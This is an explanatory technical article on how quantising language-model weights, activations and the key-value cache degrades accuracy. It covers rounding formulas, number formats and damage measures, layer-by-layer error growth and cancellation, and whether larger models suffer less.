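# How quantising weights and the key-value cache degrades language models, and whether the damage grows with model size

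## What quantisation does to a language model

Quantisation makes a trained language model smaller by storing its numbers in fewer bits. Models usually come out of training with 16 bits per number, and quantised copies use 8, 4 or occasionally 3 or 2. Quantisation rounds each number to the nearest value that the smaller format can represent. This rounding slightly changes what the model computes and makes some of its answers worse.

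Quantisation greatly reduces the storage a model needs. *Quantization from the ground up*, an introduction to the subject by the software company ngrok, uses the example of Qwen-3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion stored numbers and fills 159.4 GB at 16 bits per number. At 4.25 bits per number, a usual figure for "4-bit" storage with its overheads, it would need about 42.5 GB.

A larger model usually has more layers in which quantisation errors can accumulate, but it may also have more spare capacity to absorb them, so it is not obvious whether large models suffer more than small ones. In most benchmark comparisons, large models degrade less, but there are exceptions, and the answer depends a good deal on what "larger" means.

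### How a transformer generates text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. In a step called attention, the layer derives a query, a key and a value from each token, compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, and mixes their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Attention moves information between tokens, while the rest of the layer works on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

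Most of this work consists of multiplying weights, which are numbers fixed during training, by activations, which are numbers the model computes from the text it is processing. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the program stores them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them.

A language model generates text in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass, and in decoding, it produces new tokens one at a time. According to *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), the phases differ because the chip applies the weights it has loaded to many tokens at once during prefill, but reloads them from memory for each token during decoding. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed of prefill, while memory limits the speed of decoding. Decoding also re-reads the key-value cache at every step, and with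 long texts the cache can grow as large as the weights, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

Using fewer bits speeds up text generation as well as shrinking the file. On a MacBook with an M1 Max chip, ngrok measured 19.5 tokens per second from Qwen3.5 9B at 16 bits, 32.4 at 8 bits and 46.1 at 4 bits. On an H100, a data-centre chip, the rise from 16 to 4 bits was proportionally smaller, from 106.9 to 177.1 tokens per second. The 2-bit copy ran slower than the 4-bit copy on both machines, and ngrok could not identify why.

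### Rounding to a grid

The simplest scheme is round-to-nearest. It needs one extra number, the scale s, which is the step between neighbouring points of the grid. Jørgensen (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Language Models*, gives the symmetric version. For a set of numbers x and b bits:

s = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

q = round(x / s)

x̂ = s · q

The computer stores the integers q and a single copy of s, and reconstructs x̂ from them. With 4 bits, the divisor is 7, so q runs from −7 to 7. In ngrok's example of six weights, the largest in absolute value is −0.89, so s = 0.89 / 7 = 0.127.

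| Weight x | x / s | Stored integer q | Value read back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.89 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.890 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 1.26 | 1 | 0.127 | −0.033 |
| 0.08 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.127 | +0.047 |
| −0.13 | −1.02 | −1 | −0.127 | +0.003 |
| 0.16 | 1.26 | 1 | 0.127 | −0.033 |
| −0.54 | −4.25 | −4 | −0.509 | +0.031 |

The weights 0.16 and 0.08 have become the same number. No error exceeds s/2, here 0.064, because every weight in the range is within that distance of a grid point.

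The typical error follows from the same picture. If the error e is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2, the average of e² is

(1/s) ∫ e² de = s²/12, taken from −s/2 to s/2.

Engineers call this average squared error the energy of the noise. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the s²/12 formula requires the weights to be spread about evenly within each cell of the grid, which is a fair assumption when the cells are small. For the six weights above, s²/12 is 0.0013 and the actual average is 0.0009. The gap is unsurprising with so few weights, one of which sits exactly on the grid by construction.

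Removing one bit roughly halves the number of grid points, so the scale s roughly doubles and the noise energy roughly quadruples. This is an increase of about 6 decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the energy ratio). The increase is somewhat larger at low bit-widths because the symmetric grid omits one point to keep zero in the middle. For example, going from 4 bits to 3 reduces the grid from seven steps on each side of zero to three, so the scale grows by a factor of 7/3 and the noise by 7.4 decibels.

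Real weights follow this arithmetic closely. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, rounded the weights of the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B and measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the energy of the original weights divided by the energy of the error.

| Bits | Steps on each side of zero | Measured signal-to-noise (dB) | Measured drop from the row above | Drop predicted from the steps | Weights rounded to zero |
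|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127 | 44.3 | – | – | 0.9% |
| 6 | 31 | 32.0 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 7 | 19.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 15.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 11.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 35.3% |

Quantising the weights to 8 bits introduces an error with less than 0.01 per cent of the weights' energy. This rises to about 1.2 per cent at 4 bits and about 6.6 per cent at 3 bits, where more than a third of the weights are rounded to zero.

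Practical schemes refine this in two ways. One is to add an offset, so that the grid covers only the range the weights occupy. The six weights run from −0.89 to 0.16, so a symmetric grid leaves most of its positive half unused. With an offset, ngrok reduces the scale to 0.07 and the average error from 18% to 8.5%. The other is to give each small group of weights its own scale, so that a single very large weight stretches the grid only for its own group. Khan and colleagues used one 16-bit scale for every 64 weights, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight and explains figures such as 4.25 bits.

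### Which numbers, and in which format

Quantisation can apply to the weights alone, to both weights and activations, or to the key-value cache. In the usual shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, W8A8 means 8 bits for both, and the suffix KV8 means an 8-bit cache.

Weight-only quantisation reduces the bytes that decoding has to read, but the chip still multiplies in 16 bits. Rounding the activations too lets it multiply in the short format, which speeds up prefill and serving many users at once (Jokar, 2026, *Transforms for LLM Quantization*). The error in a rounded weight is the same for every text, whereas errors in activations and the cache vary with the text. In W4A4, both factors of every multiplication carry an error. According to Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *QATFactory*, simple rounding works well at 8 bits and is often still adequate for 4-bit weights alone,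 but breaks down at W4A4.

At milder settings, the weights seem to account for most of the loss. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) lowered the precision of a 7-billion-parameter model, openPangu-Embedded-7B, in stages. With SpinQuant, a method that rotates the numbers before rounding them, the model kept 95.1 per cent of its original accuracy with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (W4A16), 94.5 per cent with 8-bit activations (W4A8), and 94.3 per cent with an 8-bit cache as well. Reducing the weights to 4 bits lost almost 5 per cent of the original accuracy, while reducing the activations and cache to 8 bits lost less than 1 per cent more.

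The formats in common use in 2026 differ in their grids and in how many numbers share a scale.

| Format | What it stores |
|---|---|
| INT8 | Integers from −127 to 127 with a scale; common for weights and activations |
| INT4 | Sixteen evenly spaced levels at most, with a scale per group; mainly for weights |
| FP8 | 8-bit floating-point numbers, closely spaced near zero and further apart away from it |
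| NVFP4 | The values 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, in blocks of 16 with an 8-bit scale, plus one scale for the whole matrix; 4.5 bits per weight |
| MXFP4 | The same values in blocks of 32, with scales restricted to powers of two; 4.25 bits per weight |
| GGUF | A file type for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers; it holds many formats, among them Q4_K, with 4-bit integers, scales and offsets at 4.5 bits per weight |

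One model is often available in several formats. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes versions in FP8 (W8A8), INT4 (W4A16) and NVFP4, with the cache in FP8. The label "4-bit" alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. When Xu and colleagues applied round-to-nearest to Qwen3.5-9B, its average over eight tests fell from 71.7 per cent to 65.4 in NVFP4 and 44.3 in MXFP4, although both formats use the same sixteen codes and differ by only a quarter of a bit per weight.

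Quantising a model after training is called post-training quantisation. Some methods of this kind, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to find a less harmful rounding. Quantisation-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it.

### Measures of damage

Perplexity is the oldest of the usual measures. The tester feeds the model a reference text and records, at each position, the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next:

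perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 2, and lower is better. Perplexity ignores how the model shares out the remaining probability. KL divergence takes all of it into account, by comparing the original model's probabilities p with the quantised model's probabilities q over every token v in the vocabulary:

KL = average over positions of Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

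It is zero only when the two models agree exactly. The third measure, accuracy, is the share of test questions a model gets right. ngrok measured all three on copies of Qwen3.5 9B. It used Wikipedia text for the first two and, for accuracy, GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each.

| Copy | Perplexity | KL divergence | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 8.19 | – | 66.7% | 0% |
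| 8-bit | 8.19 | 0.0008 | 73.2% | 0% |
| 4-bit with offset | 8.56 | 0.059 | 62.6% | 1% |
| 4-bit symmetric | 8.71 | 0.068 | 66.2% | 4.5% |
| 2-bit with offset | 66.1 | 2.14 | 1% | 97% |

Every column shows the collapse at 2 bits. In the other rows, the differences in accuracy are mostly noise. The 8-bit copy scores 6.5 points (13 questions) higher than the original, but on a test of 198 questions, a score near 67 per cent has a standard error of more than 3 points. Perplexity and KL divergence average over many tokens, so they can detect small changes that a test of this length cannot.

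Accuracy also needs a correction for guessing. On four-option questions a ruined model that still picks a letter gets 25 per cent. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, therefore report retention:

retention = 100 × (quantised accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Correcting for guessing matters most for weak models, and therefore for comparisons between model sizes. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, 4-bit rounding lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score on four-option tests from 49.4 to 35.1 per cent. The model kept 71 per cent of its original score, but only 41 per cent of its margin above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

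Even a level score can hide a good deal of change. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Its quantised copy gets 6 of those 70 wrong, and gets 6 of the other 30 right. The accuracy is still 70 per cent, yet 12 answers have switched between right and wrong. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, put this as an identity:

change in score = (newly right − newly wrong) / number of questions

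Such switches are common. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called them flips and counted them for six quantisation schemes on seven tests. Accuracy moved by 2 points at most, while up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped, because flips from wrong to right largely offset those from right to wrong. Dutta and colleagues suggest that models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, with a smaller gap in probability between the first and second choice, so a small disturbance can reverse the order. In Llama-2-70B, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 per cent of right answers and 13.2 per cent of wrong ones. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, it has at least about a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Larger models flipped less often in these tests, although Llama-2-70B still flipped 3 to 8 per cent of its answers at 4 bits.

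Flips matter to anyone who needs the quantised model to behave like the original, but less to someone who only cares about its score. KL divergence, like flips, measures how closely the model matches the original. Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that versions with higher KL divergence generally had lower average scores, with a rank correlation of −0.72. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was zero. KL divergence still tracked how many answers had changed in those versions, but it was a poor guide to whether the changes were improvements.

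Equal KL divergence in a small model and a large one is poor evidence of equal damage. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models and counted how often the most probable next token changed. For small disturbances, that share is roughly the square root of the KL divergence multiplied by a factor that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text, so a KL divergence of 0.04 could mean that 3 per cent of the top choices changed, or 11 per cent. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, is a much more consistent guide across models and texts, because the share of changed tokens was close to it in almost every case.

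Accuracy also depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to write. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran an unchanged Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems. It scored 0.08 per cent with a limit of 8 output tokens and 93.18 per cent with a limit of 1,024. Even a limit that was generous for the original model can cut off the quantised copy if quantisation makes it write more, and the score will then mix wrong answers with unfinished ones.

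### What "larger" can mean

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which here means its number of weights. This measure is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stores 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so it needs the memory of a large model but the computation of a small one.

A model can gain parameters through wider layers or more layers, and each added layer is another place where an error can enter, grow or fade. Models with identical dimensions may have been trained on very different amounts of text, and may also produce outputs of very different lengths. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and each token depends on those before it, which is why Xu and colleagues consider such models especially sensitive to small errors.

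Comparisons within one model family usually change several of these at once, so a finding that "larger models lose less" rarely identifies which kind of size increase helped. Such comparisons can still rule out some explanations. Khan and colleagues rounded Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B in the same way, and at 4 bits the signal-to-noise ratios of the weights were practically identical, at 19.0 and 19.1 decibels. The smaller model lost 14.3 points of accuracy and the larger one 5.6, a retention of 41 per cent against 87. At 3 bits both fell to about chance. Two small models and the crudest rounding method are weak evidence for a general rule about size. But because the relative error in the weights was practically the same in both models, the difference at 4 bits must come from how that error affected the layers' computations.

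## How rounding errors arise and build up from layer to layer

Researchers measure the error caused by rounded weights by running the original model and its quantised copy on the same text and taking the difference between their hidden states after each layer. The error after a given layer depends on how much new error that layer and the earlier ones add, and on whether each layer enlarges or shrinks the error it receives.

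Zhou and colleagues measured both effects. They made 76 quantised versions of ten models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, rounding only the weights, and scored them on eleven tests. To study the effect of model size, they quantised five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, with GPTQ. To compare the models internally, they ran 128 examples each of Wikipedia text (WikiText-2), everyday scenes with alternative endings (HellaSwag) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

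### The error that one layer adds

Each output of a weight matrix is a sum of products, wᵀx, where w is a row of weights and x is the incoming activations. If rounding changes the row by δ, the output changes by δᵀx. The damage therefore depends on the activations as well as the size of δ. Suppose a row has two weights, 1.0 and 0.5, and rounding turns them into 1.1 and 0.4.

| Activations x | Original output | Quantised output | Error | Signal-to-noise ratio |
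|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 28.0 dB |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.0 dB |

The weights and their rounding errors are the same in both cases, but the signal-to-noise ratios differ by 20 decibels, a factor of 100 in energy. The effects of the two weight errors on the output mostly cancel with the first input but add up with the second, which also has a smaller correct output.

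Zhou and colleagues call the signal-to-noise ratio at the point where an error first enters the source SNR, and split it into three parts. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over all tokens of a text, scaled to remove the overall size of the activations. The average energy of the correct output is then wᵀΣw, and that of the error is δᵀΣδ. Dividing one by the other, and separating out the lengths of w and δ, gives in decibels:

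source SNR = M + S − N

M = 10 log₁₀(‖w‖² / ‖δ‖²)

S = 10 log₁₀(wᵀΣw / ‖w‖²)

N = 10 log₁₀(δᵀΣδ / ‖δ‖²)

M compares the size of the weights with the size of their rounding errors. S is large when the activations line up with the original weights, and N is large when they line up with the rounding errors. In the example, M is 18 dB for both inputs, but the first has S = 0 and N = −10, while the second has S = −10 and N = 0.

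The number of bits affects the source SNR almost entirely through M. The task changes S and N but cannot affect M, because the weights and their errors are the same for every task. GSM8K had the lowest source SNR of the three data sources, mainly because its activations lined up more closely with the rounding errors. The choice of method affects both M and N. At 3 bits, SpQR, which keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision, had the best source SNR. Its weight errors were relatively small and lined up less with the activations. AWQ's weight errors were also fairly small, but they lined up more with the activations. Round-to-nearest did badly on both error size and alignment.

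In the 3-bit Qwen3 models, M rose from the smallest model to the middle sizes and then fell slightly. S and N both tended to fall as the models grew, with opposite effects on the source SNR. The source SNR generally improved with model size, though not at every step up.

With round-to-nearest, even M hardly changes with model size, as Khan and colleagues found in two small Qwen3 models. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded four Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B to NVFP4, and the length of the weight error was between 9.47 and 9.49 per cent of the length of the weights in all four.

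Source SNR is useful only if signal-to-noise ratios are related to test scores. Zhou and colleagues checked this using the ratios in the hidden states. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect and counted how often the setting with the higher ratio also kept more of its score. This happened in 98.3 per cent of pairs that differed in bit-width and 87 to 89 per cent of pairs that differed in method. For pairs that differed in model size, the figure depended on how they summarised the ratio. Using the ratio for a typical channel (one of the numbers that make up the hidden state) gave 88 to 89 per cent. Adding up the energy of all channels and layers gave 47.7 per cent, no better than chance, because a few channels with very large values can dominate the total. Comparisons between model sizes therefore need more care than comparisons between bit-widths.

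### How the error grows with depth

An error from one layer becomes part of the input to the next. To separate inherited error from new error, Zhou and colleagues ran two computations at every layer. They passed the quantised model's hidden state through the original layer to see how an exact layer changes the inherited error. They also passed the original model's hidden state through the quantised layer to measure the error that layer creates from a clean input.

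This gives a simple recurrence for the noise-to-signal ratio R, the energy of the error divided by the energy of the original hidden state:

R(l+1) ≈ G(l) · R(l) + Q(l)

Q(l) is the new error from layer l. G(l) is the gain, and the layer amplifies the inherited error if G(l) is above 1 and reduces it if G(l) is below 1. The approximation leaves out a term in the exact equation for the overlap between the new and inherited errors. By the last layer, the new error from each layer has been multiplied by the gains of all the layers after it.

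To see how much the gain matters, suppose every layer adds Q = 0.001 and has the same gain G. After L layers, R is Q times the sum 1 + G + G² + … + G^(L−1).

| Layers | Gain per layer | Final noise-to-signal ratio | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.00 | 0.028 | 15.5 dB |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.064 | 11.9 dB |
| 28 | 1.10 | 0.134 | 8.7 dB |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.036 | 14.4 dB |

With a gain of exactly 1, the deeper model ends with more error because it has more layers, which is the intuition behind the claim that large models should suffer more. But a modest difference in gain reverses the order. The 28-layer model with a gain of 1.10 ends with almost four times as much error as the 64-layer model with a gain of 0.98. At 0.98 the ratio could never exceed 0.05, however many layers the model had. The gain also determines which layers contribute most to the final error. At 1.10, the error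 from the first of 28 layers grows thirteenfold by the end, whereas at 0.98 the error from the first of 64 layers shrinks to 28 per cent.

Among the real Qwen3 models, the larger ones generally had lower gains. At 3 bits, the 0.6B and 1.7B models amplified the inherited error through much of their middle layers. In the larger models, the gain in the middle layers stayed close to 1 or slightly below it, except for high peaks in a few isolated layers. The larger models also added less new error in most layers. Inherited error made up the largest share of the total in the early, middle and late parts of the network, so the gains affected much of the error. These trends did not always hold between neighbouring model sizes.

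The recurrence fits the measurements well. When Zhou and colleagues put the measured gains and new errors into it, the reconstructed curves explained 98 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the error on HellaSwag and 92 per cent on GSM8K. The fit was worst at some layers of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, where the omitted overlap term was not negligible.

This is direct evidence that, within one family and at 3 bits, larger models amplify errors less. However, the gains are calculated from total energy, the kind of summary that ranked model sizes no better than chance when taken over the whole network. The curves for the typical channel make the conclusion about accumulated error more credible, but they do not measure the gain. The experiment also did not change the gain to test whether accuracy would change with it.

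Theory alone would allow much faster growth. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives a worst-case bound. Suppose layer l adds an error of length at most ε(l), and a change in a layer's input can change what it adds to the hidden state by at most K times as much. Then

final error ≤ Σ ε(l) · (1 + K(l+1)) · (1 + K(l+2)) · … · (1 + K(L))

No factor is smaller than 1, so the bound can only grow with depth. With K = 0.1 in every layer, it allows the error from the first of 64 layers to grow about 400-fold. The error would grow that much only if every layer added to it in the direction it already had, and the Qwen3 measurements show far less growth.

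Normalisation is part of the reason. Most current models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each attention step and each feed-forward step. *LoaQ* (2025), which proposes a quantisation method built around this rescaling, reports that the error before rescaling keeps growing with depth, but that the error after rescaling stops growing beyond a certain point. A large error matters less when the hidden state is also large, because rescaling shrinks both.

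### Why new errors partly cancel old ones

Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because untrained models have it too. Chen and colleagues used round-to-nearest to quantise the weights of Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, and of ten models with the same architecture but random weights to NVFP4. The relative weight error was about 9.5 per cent with or without training, but the final error in the hidden state was 5.5 times as large in the random models, or 6.7 times as large relative to the hidden state itself. Random versions of Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-32B and Gemma3-4B also had relative hidden-state errors 4.0 to 7.9 times those of the trained models. Something a model acquires in training therefore slows the growth of the error.

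Chen and colleagues traced much of this to the direction of the errors. Write e for the error in the hidden state and u for the error in what a layer adds to it. Then

‖e(l)‖² = ‖e(l−1)‖² + ‖u(l)‖² + 2⟨e(l−1), u(l)⟩

The last term is twice the dot product of the inherited error and the layer's own error. It is zero when the two are at right angles and negative when they point in partly opposite directions. For example, an inherited error of length 3 and a layer error of length 1 combine to a length of √10, about 3.16, when they are at right angles. If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3, the combined length is √8.2, about 2.86, so adding the layer's error makes the total smaller than the inherited error.

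In the trained Qwen3-32B, this negative term cancelled 50.2 per cent of the squared layer errors over the first 48 layers. In the random models it never exceeded 0.16 per cent of the layer's squared error. When the error is measured relative to the hidden state, the negative term cancelled 63.4 per cent of the growth over all 64 layers, and the lengthening of the hidden state cancelled another 18.4 per cent.

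To test whether the cancellation limits the error, Chen and colleagues interfered with it in layers 17 to 48, where it was strongest. Turning each layer's error at right angles to the inherited error, without changing its length, raised the final relative error to 2.94 times its normal size. Reversing the layer's error wherever it opposed the inherited one raised the final error to 8.41 times its normal size. KL divergence also rose sharply in both cases. Because each intervention changed only the error's direction at the moment it was applied, this is causal evidence that cancellation keeps the error small. In Qwen3-8B, turning the errors in layers 6 to 23 multiplied the squared relative error by 4.8, and so the relative error by roughly 2.2. The two experiments covered different numbers of layers, so their results don't establish which model benefits more from the cancellation.

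The cancellation comes from the way a layer responds to error in its input. Chen and colleagues divided each layer's error into the part caused directly by its rounded weights and the part caused by the error it inherited in its input. The two parts were similar in size, but the response to inherited error accounted for 99.9 per cent of the cancellation. The direct effect of the rounded weights had no consistent direction relative to the inherited error. This fits the recurrence of Zhou and colleagues, in which the response to inherited error is part of the gain G. If the new error from the weights is roughly at right angles to the inherited error, a formula that adds their energies should work well, and it did.

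Nobody yet knows why training produces this behaviour. In successive checkpoints of OLMo3-7B and two smaller Pythia models, the errors were almost unrelated at the start of training and became broadly opposed later. Chen and colleagues suggest that the randomness of training might be responsible.

The cancellation also has limits. At a small number of token positions, the hidden states of the original and quantised models differed sharply in length. Chen and colleagues excluded these positions from their main averages; they made up 0.28 per cent of the total across five models and three kinds of text. Including them reduced the share of the growth that cancelled from 50.4 to 30.4 per cent. Some, but not all, of these positions produced a wrong prediction.

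In Qwen3-32B, errors also opposed each other when only the activations were in 4 bits and when both weights and activations were. Quantising both still damaged the output more, changing the most probable next token at 14.4 per cent of positions, compared with 10.6 per cent for 4-bit weights alone and 10.0 per cent for 4-bit activations alone. GPTQ and AWQ hardly altered the pattern of cancellation in Qwen3-4B. Stronger cancellation did not always mean a better quantised model, because the amount of new error also mattered.

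None of this establishes that larger models cancel errors better. On the same three kinds of text, 4-bit weights raised the average prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 0.017 for Qwen3-8B and by about 0.031 for Qwen3-32B. The average KL divergence was 0.060 for the 8B model and about 0.071 for the 32B model. The damage is small in both cases, and KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different models, but neither measure shows an advantage for the 32B model. OLMo3-32B, which is the same size but from another family, had a KL divergence of only 0.019. At this mild level of damage, training and architecture may matter at least as much as size.

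A small experiment with models trained from scratch is further evidence against a simple rule. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) compares standard transformers of 194 and 730 million parameters. Both have 24 layers, but the larger one has hidden states twice as wide, so the comparison isolates width, unlike comparisons within the Qwen3 family. The larger standard model had the greater loss under quantisation. An alternative design, which does not add each layer's result to the existing hidden state, largely kept its accuracy at W8A16 and W8A8. One pair of small models is limited evidence, but it shows that extra width alone does not protect a model from quantisation damage.

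### From the last hidden state to the next token

Even with cancellation, a considerable error reaches the end of the network. In Qwen3-32B, Chen and colleagues measured a final error about a quarter as long as the hidden state, averaged over the three kinds of text. Yet the model's average accuracy on six tests fell by only 0.43 percentage points. The drop is small because of the last step, which turns the hidden state into a score for each token.

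Most of the final error is a change of direction. After the last normalisation, the quantised model's hidden state pointed 12.5 degrees away from the original on average, while its length changed by only 3.7 per cent. The model computes a token's score as the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector for that token, so the score depends on the angle between the two. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most ways of turning the hidden state move it neither towards nor away from any particular token vector. For a turn by a small angle α in a random direction, the expected change in the angle to a token vector is

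α · √(2 / (π(d − 1)))

where d is the number of dimensions. For Qwen3-32B, the formula predicts that these angles change about 90 times less than the hidden state turns. The measured factor was 79, with an average change of only 0.16 degrees. Real errors do not have to point in random directions, but the prediction comes close.

Tokens with high scores have further protection. For a given turn of the hidden state, the relative change in a token's score is roughly proportional to tan θ, where θ is the angle between the token's vector and the hidden state. Highly ranked tokens tend to have smaller angles, so their scores tend to change by a smaller proportion. The tangent is 1.7 at 60 degrees and 11.4 at 85 degrees, so the same turn would change the score of a token at 85 degrees by a proportion more than six times as large. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in every model they tested,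 including mixture-of-experts models. Since most of the probability belongs to the top few tokens, errors in the scores of lower-ranked tokens have little effect on the output.

Wide models may have an advantage, because in the formula the change in each angle is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, d. Doubling the width would reduce the change by a factor of about 1.4. But the angles between the hidden state and the token vectors may also differ in a wider model, and the experiments did not vary width on its own.

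The top tokens are only partly protected. The most probable token changed at 8.3 to 12.7 per cent of positions, depending on the text, and about 85 per cent of the top ten tokens stayed in the top ten. As with the flipped test answers, tokens with nearly equal probabilities are the most likely to change order. In all these measurements, both models received the same preceding text at every position, so the results exclude the effect of a changed token on the text that follows.

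### Why some inputs fail under most methods

Quantisation harms predictions on some inputs much more than on others, and averages over a text hide these differences. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much quantisation worsened predictions of individual passages of web text. They tested four models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama3-70B, with 3- and 4-bit weights from AWQ, GPTQ and two other methods. The methods round weights in quite different ways, but their errors tended to be largest on the same passages, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods.

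Such a high correlation suggests that a passage's vulnerability depends on the original model and the input rather than on the details of the rounding. Chang and colleagues found that the size of the hidden states in the unquantised model helped to predict which passages would have large errors after quantisation. They also replaced activations in the quantised models and read out predictions from earlier layers, and found that the vulnerable passages depended on precise hidden states in the late layers. The gates that control which signals pass through each layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, were especially important for keeping perplexity low.

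Experiments by Chen and colleagues show one way the length of the hidden state vector can affect how error builds up. In the later layers of Qwen3-32B, the relative error grew faster on mathematics problems than on ordinary web text. The layers added vectors of similar length in both cases, but the hidden states were shorter on the mathematics problems, so each addition and its error were larger relative to the hidden state. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the additions in layers 36 to 64 to match their relative strength on web text, the final squared error on the mathematics problems fell by 48.8 per cent.

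Smaller models show the same dependence on the input. *SPEAR* (2026), which presents a system for correcting quantisation errors while a model runs, compares the hidden states of Llama models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters before and after quantisation to 4 bits. It uses nine inputs and measures cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. In every combination of model and quantisation method, at least a quarter of the output tokens had a similarity more than 0.2 lower on the worst input than on the best, and in some combinations the share was as high as 66 per cent. Nine inputs are very few, but the spread appeared with round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ. A comparison of model sizes can therefore depend on which texts the testers choose.

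### Blurred signals at 4 bits and broken components at 2

At very low precision, it is no longer adequate to describe the error as a disturbance to a computation that still works. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, compared 4-bit and 2-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B on simple factual prompts such as "The capital of [X] is". They repeated the main tests on Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The 4-bit Llama, quantised with GPTQ, gave wrong answers for 27 per cent of the facts that the original model answered correctly, against about 12 per cent for each of the other three. The 2-bit models failed almost completely.

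When the 4-bit Llama was wrong, the correct answer usually remained among its five most probable tokens. At 2 bits, the correct answer fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model tended to produce common tokens such as "the" or a full stop. Zhou and colleagues also applied the model's final output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, to see which tokens those states already made probable. The correct answer still gained probability in the middle and late layers of the 4-bit copy, though less than in the original, but it never did so in the 2-bit copy.

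Activation patching tests whether the rest of the network can use a correct signal. The researchers copied a hidden state from the original model into the quantised one, at a single layer and token, and let the quantised model continue from there. In the 4-bit model, replacing the state at the last token of the subject (the country's name, in the example) in an early layer greatly raised the probability of the correct answer, so the later layers could still process the information when they received an accurate version of it. In the 2-bit model, the same replacement had almost no effect.

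At 2 bits, the feed-forward layers broke down. Each neuron in them has a gate, and the sign of the gate's input largely determines whether the neuron is active or suppressed. More than 30 per cent of these signs flipped. Of the neurons among the most active 1 per cent in either the original or the quantised copy, only about a tenth were in that group in both. With AWQ instead of GPTQ, nearly 80 per cent of the signs flipped in the middle layers, more than if the signs had been random. Attention also broke down, spreading over many tokens instead of concentrating on the relevant ones. At 4 bits, most gate inputs kept their signs, and the outputs of the feed-forward layers still pointed in roughly the same direction as the original's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 even on the facts that the model got wrong.

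Quantising very few layers to 2 bits is enough to cause the collapse. Zhou and colleagues took factual questions that the 4-bit Llama had answered correctly and quantised the original model's layers to 2 bits one after another, starting from the bottom.

| Layers in 2 bits | Facts still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| First layer only | 65.5% |
| First two | 41.7% |
| First four | 10.7% |
| First six | 2.5% |

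The remaining layers could not recover the lost information, even though they were all at full precision. The reverse arrangement also failed. When the early layers had 4 or 8 bits, the hidden states stayed close to the originals until the first 2-bit layers, where the similarity collapsed.

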